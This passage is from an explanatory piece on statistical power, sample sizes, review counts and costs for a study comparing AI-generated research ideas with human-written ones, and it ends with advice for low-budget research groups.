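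The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a difference of 0.8 points, about the size of the gap in 2024,

n = 2 × 7.84 × 1.77 / 0.64 ≈ 43.

Detecting a difference half as large, 0.4 points, would take four times as many ideas, about 173 per group. The 2024 study had 49 per group, which was enough to detect a gap as large as the one it found, but not one half that size. If the true gap were 0.4, a study with 49 ideas per group would produce a significant result only about one time in three. The observed gap would have to be at least 0.53 to be significant, so any significant result in favour of the AI ideas would overstate the true gap.

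Comparing AI ideas with both quick and published human ideas requires two tests, so each needs a stricter significance threshold. This raises the number needed per group from 43 to about 52.

A study can use fewer ideas if each one gets more reviews. With five reviews per idea instead of 2.3, the average scores are less noisy, and about 30 ideas per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.8 points in a single comparison. This would be slightly cheaper at the 2024 rates, because a new human idea costs as much as 12 reviews. However, 30 ideas represent a field less well than 43, and extra reviews of the same ideas can't make up for a narrow selection.

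This design would cost about $42,000, excluding anchors and the organisers' time. That assumes 52 ideas in each of three groups with three reviews per idea, 20 decoys with five reviews each, an hour's search for every idea, and ten extra minutes per review for restating and predicting. Having people execute ten ideas from each group would add about $80,000. If the finished projects' scores vary as much as the proposals' scores did, comparing ten per group would reliably detect only gaps of about 1.7 points or more. Executing a small subset is therefore more useful for learning how ideas fail than for deciding which group is better.

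A research group with little money should keep the restatement, the prediction and the guess about the source, because they add only a few minutes to each review. It can limit searches to the ideas it wants to pursue and a random sample of the rest. Decoys are worth keeping even in a small assessment, since four of them with five reviews each would cost only about $500.
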